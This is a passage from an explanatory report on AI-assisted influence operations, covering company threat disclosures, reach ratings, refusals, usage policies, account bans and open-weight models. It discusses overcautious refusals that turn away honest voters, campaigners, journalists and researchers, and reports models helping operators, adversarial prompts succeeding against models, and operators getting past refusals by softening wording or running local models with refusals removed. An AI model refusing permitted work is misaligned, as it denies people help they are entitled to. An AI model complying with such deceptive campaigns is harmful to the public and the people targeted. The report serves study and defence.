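OpenAI did not name the outlets, but journalists identified some of them. NPR names Daily Kos, a progressive American site, and Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down their author pages. At Daily Kos, a persona posted in the community section, which is open to anyone who signs up and which staff do not review before publication. The total of almost 100 therefore includes such posts and republished copies, as well as articles that editors accepted. Few of the 2 million people who follow an outlet on Facebook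 are likely to read any one article about Iran.

The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is useful because the same operators used the same model on overlapping subjects. The articles had the advantage of appearing in outlets that already had readers.

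Linvill told NPR that AI helped the operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thinks an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. If he is right, capability restriction might have prevented some of these placements, or at least forced the operators to pay a fluent writer. Restriction would have made much less difference to the hoax in Lima.

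### Why some content travelled further

OpenAI says that among the 30 influence operations it exposed over two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

This pattern is partly due to how the Breakout Scale works. An operation can reach Category Four as soon as a news site publishes its article, even if hardly anyone reads it. One example is Trolling Stone, an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and most of the operation's comments were replies to its own articles. A typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI still put the operation at the low end of Category Four because some of its articles appeared on regional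 news sites in Argentina.

No Bell got the same rating in the same way. Its largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but African news sites published its articles, many of them under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. OpenAI gives no readership figures for the articles in either case. It also could not establish readership for Sponsored Discontent, and thought the operation's Chinese operators might have paid for at least some of their space in Latin American media.

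Fish Food, which OpenAI put at the top of Category Three, may have reached more people than either of the two operations at the low end of Category Four. Its operators wrote material for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and for accounts on X and Telegram that declared no connection to Rybar. OpenAI rated Fish Food lower because the company saw no mainstream news outlet pick up the content. The scale classifies operations by how their content spreads, so a higher category does not always mean a larger audience.

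Fish Food also provides something close to an experiment on what makes a post spread. One operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The same model wrote all the tweets in one batch, so differences in the writing are unlikely to explain much of this gap. OpenAI concludes that follower counts were probably decisive. Six tweets are a small sample, and the accounts may have differed in other ways. For example, a large account may have more active followers, or X may recommend its posts to more strangers. But these are also features of the account that a better language model would not supply.

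A much larger tally comes from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against Chinese dissidents and foreign critics. According to one report, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments.

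The unit did not lack staff. Another report put the number of operators in its province at 300. The low success rate is more believable than a high one, since officials usually want their results to look good. The true rate may be even lower, because the unit's own fake accounts could have supplied some of the shares and comments.

A threshold of 300 doesn't show how many people saw the posts that fell below it. If each of them had a few dozen readers, the total audience would still be large. OpenAI's searches suggest that many had no genuine readers. It looked for posts from a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The campaign had gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The most popular YouTube video OpenAI found had four views, and most of the tweets had no engagement. Some posts had probably disappeared by then, because the user who had asked ChatGPT for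 help reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Two of Anthropic's September cases differ in much the same way as the accounts that posted the Fish Food tweets. In one, an operator used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites aimed at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different readers. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operator also had to manufacture an audience, using more than 250 fake accounts to comment on and share the articles.

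In the other case, four users, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, produced material for Russian state media. They could send Claude's text to broadcasters and Telegram channels that already had audiences, so they did not need to build their own. Anthropic matched some of the text to published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output Claude had helped to write.

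### From limited reach to limited danger

Most of the disclosed operations reached few people, which is good evidence that an operator gains little by filling social media with posts from accounts that nobody follows. It is weaker evidence that AI-enabled influence operations in general pose little danger, because the disclosures cover only operations that companies caught and chose to describe.

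A company can catch only operators who use its models. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may or may not be innocent. Operators who keep to such requests are difficult to spot, and the developer cannot see those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The Chinese unit's reports described systematic use of locally run models, which OpenAI learned about because one user put the reports into ChatGPT. Careless operators are therefore probably over-represented among those caught, and they may also be worse at reaching people.

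Other selection effects, however, favor operations that reach more people. An operation that spreads widely gives platforms and journalists more chances to notice it. Companies also prefer to publish striking cases, and Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, rather than typical misuse. The published cases therefore cannot show whether undetected operations usually reach more people or fewer. The rise in the highest rating, from Two in May 2024 to Five in October 2026, also does not establish that operations are becoming more effective, because OpenAI may have caught a different kind of operator.

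A company that finds an operation may see only part of it. The Russian operators described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) tried to use other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. In the Bangladeshi case, the operator rotated through many Claude accounts, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the stories. The operator wanted the stories for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy. Nobody measured whether those viewers believed the stories, so the lack of evidence that they did is only weak reassurance.

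### Operators' claims and companies' interests

Investigators can fill some gaps using operators' internal documents, but operators often exaggerate. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had not caused. Lautman reports that they also claimed credit for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly continued the influence work of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind Dark Clark, so these two claims may have been true. Firms that sell influence also have a motive to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's dashboard, for instance, recorded figures in the millions that Anthropic could not verify.

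The documents seem more reliable about methods than about results. WGBH (2025) reports that an operation OpenAI called Sneer Review often generated both a post and the comments replying to it. Its operators used ChatGPT to write a performance review of how they had set up and run the campaign, and OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched the review.

Dark Clark's Category Five rating, the only one given, depends on whether Russian operators started the hoax with a forged email. OpenAI found the press coverage of the event in Peru and the Polish politician's response, so both are real. The claim about the forged email seems to rest much more heavily on the operators' own reports, and they sometimes took credit for other people's work. Their account is detailed and fits what happened, which makes it plausible, but if they invented their part in the hoax, the rating should be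 lower.

AI companies have a conflict of interest when they report these cases. Catching an operation shows that a company is watching for misuse, and a low rating suggests that its product did little harm. The conflict is most obvious in OpenAI's June 2026 report. OpenAI needs data centres, and CyberScoop points out that it is "not a neutral party" in the American debate about them. Accounts connected to the Tech and Tariffs campaign also targeted OpenAI, falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

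OpenAI devoted a whole report to these two campaigns even though they had almost no audience, and it called data centres and other AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. It does not claim that opposition to data centres is a Chinese project, though some readers might infer this. It gave the campaigns the lowest possible rating. If OpenAI's interests influenced the report, they probably affected the choice of case and the framing more than the finding about reach.

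Outsiders can check some findings. After OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) contacted a listed author who had not known the website was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that at least three current and former experts at her institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, were on the list and had never heard of it. Meta reviewed information from OpenAI and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It also said the operators had tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

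These checks support OpenAI's account of the deception. They are less useful for establishing who was responsible, since the evidence that the operators were in Russia comes largely from their ChatGPT accounts. One clue on the website is an article about Germany that mentions "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light where an English or German writer would have written "traffic-light coalition" in their own language. But a Slavic speaker living elsewhere could also have written that phrase. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do. Reports that covered dull cases as well as striking ones would also give outsiders a better idea of what is typical.

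### Harm without an audience

An operation meant to frighten one person does not need a large audience. The Chinese status reports that recorded so many unnoticed posts also described campaigns against individual dissidents. Operators made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, who was alive, and posted them in bulk. They claimed to have used over 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account on X, posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images by direct message and filing false complaints. In another case, operators reportedly posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident apparently living in the United States that their public statements had broken the law.

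According to the reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether. OpenAI could not verify all of this but found supporting evidence. An X account calling itself Jie's funeral committee had published an obituary in August 2023, the same month that the rumour spread, according to Voice of America's Chinese service. X had restricted the account of another target, Hui Bo, and a search for his name brought up impostors. But Hui's account was still active at the end of November 2025, as were two others that the user had described as targets.

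OpenAI gave this activity no Breakout rating. For Vague Focus, it rated the public posts but had too little evidence to assess the covert approaches to individuals. A unit whose propaganda fails almost completely can therefore still drive people out of public debate.

### The missing comparisons

The Breakout Scale does not measure changes of belief, so even Dark Clark's Category Five rating does not show whether the Bandera story made any voter in Poland or Peru think worse of Ukraine. It is also unclear what would have happened without the hoax, since Poles and Ukrainians were arguing about Bandera long before it, and a far-right politician looking for a reason to propose an entry ban might soon have found another. OpenAI wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" existing tensions.

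Comparing the same operation with and without AI would show how much the technology contributed. OpenAI thought Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. In February 2026, Google similarly reported no breakthrough capability among influence operators using its models. Anthropic sees a larger contribution in some of its cases. It judged that Claude gave the Iranian state-aligned accounts plans and materials that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office, and let the Russian state-media workers produce as much as a team of trained editors.

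The companies' judgements are compatible, because an operator can save a lot of labour without gaining any readers. But Anthropic's judgements are estimates of what the work would have required without Claude. The before-and-after study of DC Weekly is stronger evidence about production, though not about audience.

Nobody knows, either, how far these operations would have spread if the companies had not banned them, because a ban can come before an operation has tried to use what it has built. The Burke Institute's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each when OpenAI reported on them, and most of its social media posts had few views. OpenAI was more concerned about the supposed experts, the borrowed research and the sovereignty index, which the operators could use in larger campaigns later. Those remained in place after the ban, and the website was still publishing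 when Brandt wrote about the case the following week.

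## Refusals by AI models

A company usually bans an operator only after its model has produced something for the operation. A refusal comes earlier and denies the operator the requested plan, text or code. Refusals don't require an investigator, so they can work on a new user's first request.

### From a written rule to a refusal

The process starts with a usage policy, a public document that lists what customers may not do with a company's models. The policy affects a model's answers only once the developer builds it into the system, mainly through training. In outline, the model answers many sample requests, people or other models grade the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns a general tendency to decline certain kinds of request, rather than a list of forbidden sentences, so it can decline requests that nobody foresaw, but it can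 also miss harmful ones or decline harmless ones.

Companies add more safeguards once a model is in use. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Classifiers are separate programs that look for signs of a violation, and companies can use them to block a request or an answer. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes combining training, system prompts and classifiers. Classifiers make mistakes, and under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

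Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place. When the safeguards were off, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, which no earlier model had managed. Anthropic thought that even these two would need substantial human direction in a real campaign. But refusals matter more as models improve, because an operator loses little when a model that would have done the job badly refuses.

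A model can also give a weaker answer instead of refusing. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws cartoon-style pictures when someone asks for an image of election interference, so that viewers are less likely to mistake them for photographs. This still allows satire but makes the images less useful as fake evidence of ballot stuffing.

### What the policies forbid

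OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid deceiving people about elections. They differ over open political persuasion, and over how precisely they describe covert campaigns.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered rules from several parts of the company's policy into one section on deceptive campaigns, which took effect on 12 November. Users may not invent people, news outlets or organisations to mislead others about who is speaking or how widely a view is held. They may not hide who sponsors a message meant to sway the public, or spread content through outlets that only appear independent. The section also covers building or selling tools for such campaigns, and planting misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on. It applies to both commercial and political deception.

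Separate rules on democratic processes forbid false information about voting, fabricated statements by candidates, and mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Open campaigning is allowed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November policy dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

OpenAI also restricts open campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar anyone from using its services to produce or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers emails, texts, social media posts and messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. Campaigns may still ask for help with internal memos, polling summaries, or a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI presents these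 capability restrictions as a way to support societal adaptation, saying they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter and more general. Where the aim is to deceive, it forbids misleading claims about democratic processes, undisclosed impersonation, and passing off AI content as purely human work. It does not mention campaigning or influence operations, although most influence operations would break one of these rules. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is much greater than the harm.

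A model can apply some of these rules more easily than others. If a user asks for 500 text messages supporting a named candidate, the model can tell from the request alone that it breaks OpenAI's rule on campaigning. To apply a rule against hidden sponsorship, the model would need facts from outside the conversation, such as whose name will appear on the messages. However, OpenAI's campaigning rule also stops honest campaigns, and it does little against a covert campaign about, say, electricity prices that never mentions a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Such a campaign would break OpenAI's rules on deception, which are harder for the model to apply.

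### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI, the draft plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her;
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents;
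- stirring up anger about the cost of living, with fake accounts and the help of local internet users;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- directing anger at American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China;
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and for a time the user stopped entering requests. At the end of October the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The operators had gone ahead with the first five themes and, according to the report, had asked Japanese influencers for support. The report didn't mention Inner Mongolia, the subject that had prompted the campaign.

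OpenAI then looked for the campaign online and found a hashtag from the report, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October. Accounts posted it with memes that linked Takaichi to the far right or complained about tariffs. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but OpenAI's models did not appear to have made them. The unit reportedly ran Chinese models on its own machines, so it had alternatives to ChatGPT.

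Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. No video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views, and the campaign's most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108.

The refusal reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) did not stop the campaign. It seems to have delayed the operators by about two weeks at most, and even that assumes they were waiting for ChatGPT's help.

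The campaign's tiny audience also can't be attributed to the refusal. A more direct explanation is that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, by the user's own count. The surviving accounts that OpenAI describes were mostly new or barely active, and a better plan would not have given them followers. Isolating the refusal's effect would require a similar campaign that ChatGPT had helped to plan, and there isn't one.

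The campaign's wording is one faint sign that the refusal had an effect. In November, accounts began using a second version of the hashtag that meant the same thing in more natural Japanese. ChatGPT might well have suggested this version at the start, so the refusal may have made the campaign's wording slightly clumsier for a few weeks. However, the video with the corrected hashtag did no better than the others on the YouTube channel.

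OpenAI might never have connected the plan to the campaign if the user had not come back, and it learned much of what it knows about the unit from the user's other status reports. A stricter model might have refused to edit any of the reports. The operators would then have lost a convenient way to edit them, but OpenAI would probably have learned less about the operators.

### The Malaysian platform

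The operator in Anthropic's Malaysian case kept using the model after it refused. Anthropic linked the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, which it presented as a defence against disinformation. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and combined census data with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, focusing on race, religion and royalty. Its sham news site, Malaysia Pulse, rewrote and republished stories under false bylines, including some from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed.

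The operator also used Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude refused several of these requests in whole or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator settled for what Anthropic calls "sanitized wording" and continued to build the same capability.

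These refusals changed the language more than they changed the platform. Milder wording might make a false allegation less damaging to its target, but it might also make the dossier sound more sober and so more believable. The operation lost access to Claude when Anthropic's detection systems led investigators to the account and the company removed it.

Refusals were limited in different ways in the two cases. ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi plan as a whole, but the operators carried it out by other means. Claude objected to particular passages, and the operator could accept each objection without giving up anything essential. A refusal hinders an operation more when it withholds a part that the operator can't easily reword or get elsewhere.

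### Requests that look innocent

In the "gray zone" that OpenAI describes, a model often can't distinguish an influence operator from an honest user. A tenants' association might ask a model to translate thirty comments about rising rents into Malay, and so might an operator who plans to post them under the names of thirty invented tenants. The text could be identical and entirely true in both cases. The second case is deceptive because of the accounts that will publish the comments, and the model has no information about those accounts.

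An influence operation can consist largely of translation, editing and coding tasks that also have legitimate uses. Officials need their status reports edited, for example, and legitimate marketing agencies need dashboards that track likes and views across many accounts. A model that assesses each task separately may refuse none of them, but refusing them all would make it useless to translators, editors and programmers.

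A longer conversation gives the model more evidence of the user's intent, and a company can also look for patterns across an account's whole history. Anthropic, for example, found a Bangladeshi operator who used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request headlines, invented stories and image prompts in fixed batches. Although one news item from that program might pass for a writing exercise, 1,500 headlines would not. By the time such a pattern is clear, the model has usually produced a lot of material, and the company responds by banning the account.

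The Malaysian operator used Claude to build the network of fake accounts, including features that helped the accounts evade platforms' detection systems. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. These requests are hard to interpret as innocent, so where Claude helped, it probably simply missed requests that it should have refused.

### Measured refusal rates

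Refusal tests give very different results for different models. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports tests of eight models for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The testers used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model break its rules. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that succeeded for misinformation and for "harmful" content, which covers crime, weapons, drugs, hate speech and self-harm. A lower percentage means stronger resistance.

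| Model | Misinformation prompts that succeeded | Harmful-content prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI, with safety training removed | 80% | 74.5% |

If Claude or GPT-5 refuses a request, an operator could therefore switch to a model that refuses much less often. The range was similar for prompts about politics, from 6% for Claude to 88% for the Huihui model.

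Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 resisted nearly all the harmful-content prompts but complied with most of the misinformation prompts. On misinformation, Gemini scored only about nine points better than a model deliberately stripped of its safety training. Developers may have put less effort into getting models to refuse propaganda than into getting them to refuse help with weapons. Propaganda is also harder to recognise, since a slanted news story looks much like any other.

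These scores are not ordinary refusal rates, because the prompts were designed to get the models to comply. Across the test, only 12% of plain, direct requests succeeded. The misinformation category included false claims about health, finance and natural disasters as well as politics, but not the true but deceptively sourced material that many operations use. The models date from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that contributed to the work, has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

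Anthropic's own tests from April 2026 cover two later models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The company wrote 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Opus responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet to 99.8%, or all but about one.

Both models did worse in simulated conversations that followed an influence operation's tactics step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. The drop is consistent with an operation being harder to recognise in stages than in a single blunt request. At these rates, an operator with hundreds of conversations would still get help in some of them, although Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring and system prompt that it adds after release. Anthropic also designed and graded the tests itself, so the results are weak evidence of how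 Claude compares with other companies' models.

### The cost of refusing too much

Anthropic's 600-prompt test includes 300 legitimate requests so that a model that refuses every political request would fail half of it. The results suggest that Claude rarely refuses clear-cut legitimate requests. Opus made no mistakes on these 300, which by a standard statistical rule of thumb is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

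Even a 1% rate of wrongful refusals could matter, because honest users far outnumber operators. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of conversations in the United States were about elections or voting, and requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002%. If Claude wrongly refused 1% of the election conversations, it would turn away two or three honest users for every rule-breaking request. If it wrongly refused 1% of all political conversations, which were 5.75% of the total, it would turn away almost 30.

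The harm to honest users is probably smaller than this suggests, since most people only wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, and a model has little reason to refuse that. Anthropic's analysis may also have missed some rule-breaking requests. But honest requests outnumber rule-breaking ones by even more as a vote approaches. On Election Day more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about ten times the share in the earlier sample, and misuse "remained rare". People asked for help with a decision much more often in judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests. Overcautious refusals would deny voters help where they may have few other sources.

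The rules themselves may hinder campaigners more than the refusals do. A council candidate with two volunteers can't use ChatGPT to write one email for renters and another for homeowners, even if the volunteers check every word. A party with paid copywriters loses much less. Covert operators intend to break the rules anyway, so a ban on open campaigning most affects the people who obey it. OpenAI could reply that cheap mass persuasion might be harmful even when honest, but that is a different problem from influence operations.

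Rijo reports that Anthropic's new policy no longer lists journalism among the high-risk uses, which require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. Journalists can still encounter refusals because investigating an operation may require them to translate its propaganda or work out how its personas operate, and such requests can closely resemble an operator's.

Researchers face the same difficulty more acutely, because some experiments require a model to write propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues could not have measured how persuasive GPT-3's articles were if GPT-3 had refused to write them. Anthropic does not report separate test results for journalists or researchers, so they can take only limited reassurance from the near-perfect scores.

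Exemptions could reduce this problem. Anthropic explicitly permits authorised security research on computer systems, and lets approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Its disinformation rules make an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but not for research. Google's written exceptions for scientific and educational work are broader, but they help a researcher only if the company's models and filters can distinguish research on propaganda from propaganda itself, or if someone at the company is willing to check.

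## Account bans, regional blocks and open-weight models

Access control restricts who can use a model, whereas a refusal stops only one request and the user can try again. A company can block users by country, check their identity when they sign up, and close their accounts if they misuse the model. These measures work only while the company runs the model on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs no account, so the value of a ban depends partly on how good the downloadable models are.

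### From sign-up to ban

The first barrier is geographical. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, but operators in all three countries gained access by disguising their location. The three Iranian accounts that Anthropic removed in 2026 belonged to people working within or for state propaganda institutions, who hid their location both when they registered and afterwards. Regional blocks probably deter casual users more than they deter government offices.

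Most companies ask for an email address or a phone number at sign-up, and they could ask for more. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, recalls that the first users of GPT-3 had to describe what they wanted it for. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 about eighteen months after announcing the model. Stricter checks, such as proof that each applicant is a real person, would make replacement accounts more expensive for operators, but honest users would have to go through the checks too.

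Once an account is active, automated systems look for signs of misuse, some of which are conspicuous. A Kenyan user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. But the user made the same kind of request for Kenyan shops and brands, so the pattern alone would not have distinguished a political operation from marketing.

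Investigators then try to establish who is behind an account and where its output went. They often need outside help, because an AI company cannot see what happens to a text after the user copies it. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker who was using Claude to produce material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform, provided the tip that led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. Banned users may therefore try a rival company's model before an open one, and companies can make this harder by sharing information.

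A ban closes the accounts investigators know about. Anthropic also bars the organisation behind them and adjusts its detection systems to recognise the operator's methods, so it can catch new accounts sooner.

The last step is to share indicators, which are web addresses, account names and technical identifiers that other companies can search for. Anthropic traced the network of about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites looked unrelated but ran from a single hosting set-up, and Anthropic published the identifier that connects them. A hosting company or a social media platform could use it to find the whole network. If these companies act on it, the operator loses websites and fake accounts that took weeks to build, a heavier loss than access to one chatbot.

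### One operator, 29 accounts

The Bangladeshi operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-54006, shows how long one determined person can sustain an influence operation. The operator worked from Gaibandha, a northern district, and promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the uprising of July 2024. The operator also invented stories accusing the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

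Each batch that the operator's program requested contained 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted output equal to about 100 such batches, which the operator spread over 29 accounts, an average of three to four batches per account. The operator rotated accounts partly to get around per-account usage limits, so the number of accounts does not show how often Anthropic caught the operator. It does suggest that new accounts were easy enough to get that the operator could treat them as disposable.

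Claude was also only one of the tools the operation used. It could not generate images, so the image prompts probably went to another company's model. Other software turned the stories into audio and video, and a separate script queued the videos on YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead. Closing the Claude accounts would not remove videos already in the queue. Only YouTube could do that, so Anthropic, which expects the operator to return, passed its indicators to the platforms.

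### What operators give away

Operators who use a supervised model often reveal information to the company that outsiders could not have learned from their posts. The Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly named their cities, institutions and roles in conversation, and some of their documents had official footers. An operator working for the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a master file that listed senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. That work included a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and speeches for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

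Business documents can be just as revealing. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients and to edit a proposal for an election interference team in Africa. According to OpenAI, the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried out these plans, so they may have been little more than a sales pitch. The Chinese operators who posted about American data centres uploaded a report about Facebook, in which they analysed its groups, advertising tools, recommendations and reporting systems, and discussed keeping backup accounts. Knowing which defences the operators had studied would presumably be useful to Facebook's investigators.

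A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports that mentioned over 100 tactics. One was to open Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before they could do so themselves. OpenAI searched Bluesky and found five accounts impersonating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Much of the activity the user described, including the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, does not seem to have involved ChatGPT, and OpenAI could investigate only because the user had asked for help with the reports.

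Banning an account ends the information the company gets from it. If the operator moves to a model on a private computer, nobody outside the operation will see its next status reports. A company therefore has a reason to watch a suspicious account for a while before closing it, although its model may be helping the operation in the meantime.

### Operators who run their own models

Substitution of this kind is already happening, though the evidence is better for Russia than for China. According to the Chinese user's reports, the unit's local models helped with monitoring, profiling people, translation and writing. One monthly report said that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. "Experimented" may also mean that a few staff tried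 the models and did not keep using them.

The Russian case is CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, a network that publishes fake news sites. Its main operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU). The security company Recorded Future counted at least 300 new CopyCop sites in the first nine months of 2025 (*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, 2025). The company concludes that the network writes its articles with small Llama 3 models, which Meta released as open weights and others have modified to remove their refusals. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers.

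Several pieces of evidence support this conclusion. Dougan told French media in an interview that he did not rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script that calls software for running models locally. Infrastructure linked to him hosted a login page for a private chatbot. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained about the Western bias of existing models and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a Llama model on. CopyCop's sites also published some of the model's replies by mistake, including one with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023, which roughly fits Llama 3. Dougan has an obvious interest in sounding technically accomplished, but the published replies are hard to explain except as careless use of a language model.

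CopyCop is especially informative because it used to rely on a model supervised by its provider. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* describes strong technical ties between CopyCop and DC Weekly, the fake American news site that adopted GPT-3 in September 2023. Within about two years, the people behind these sites had apparently moved from OpenAI's model to their own. Dougan attributed the move to the models' politics. He did not say a ban had forced him out, and he may also have wanted privacy.

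Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which Recorded Future thinks explains some of CopyCop's mistakes after its move to local models. One published article included the model's reply that the text it had been given was unclear and that it needed more context. Errors like this help investigators spot the sites. They also occur with models that aren't run locally, since DC Weekly had accidentally published some of GPT-3's notes.

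The poorer writing does not seem to have limited CopyCop's reach. According to Recorded Future, its stories routinely reach Breakout Categories Three and Four and have reached Five, which is further than most of the operations that AI companies have caught. The stories that spread are fabrications, such as deepfakes and interviews with fake whistleblowers, that pro-Russian influencers promote. As at DC Weekly, the rewritten news is mostly filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news. A small model can write this filler well enough, because hardly anyone needs to read it closely.

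### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are now three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and another open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

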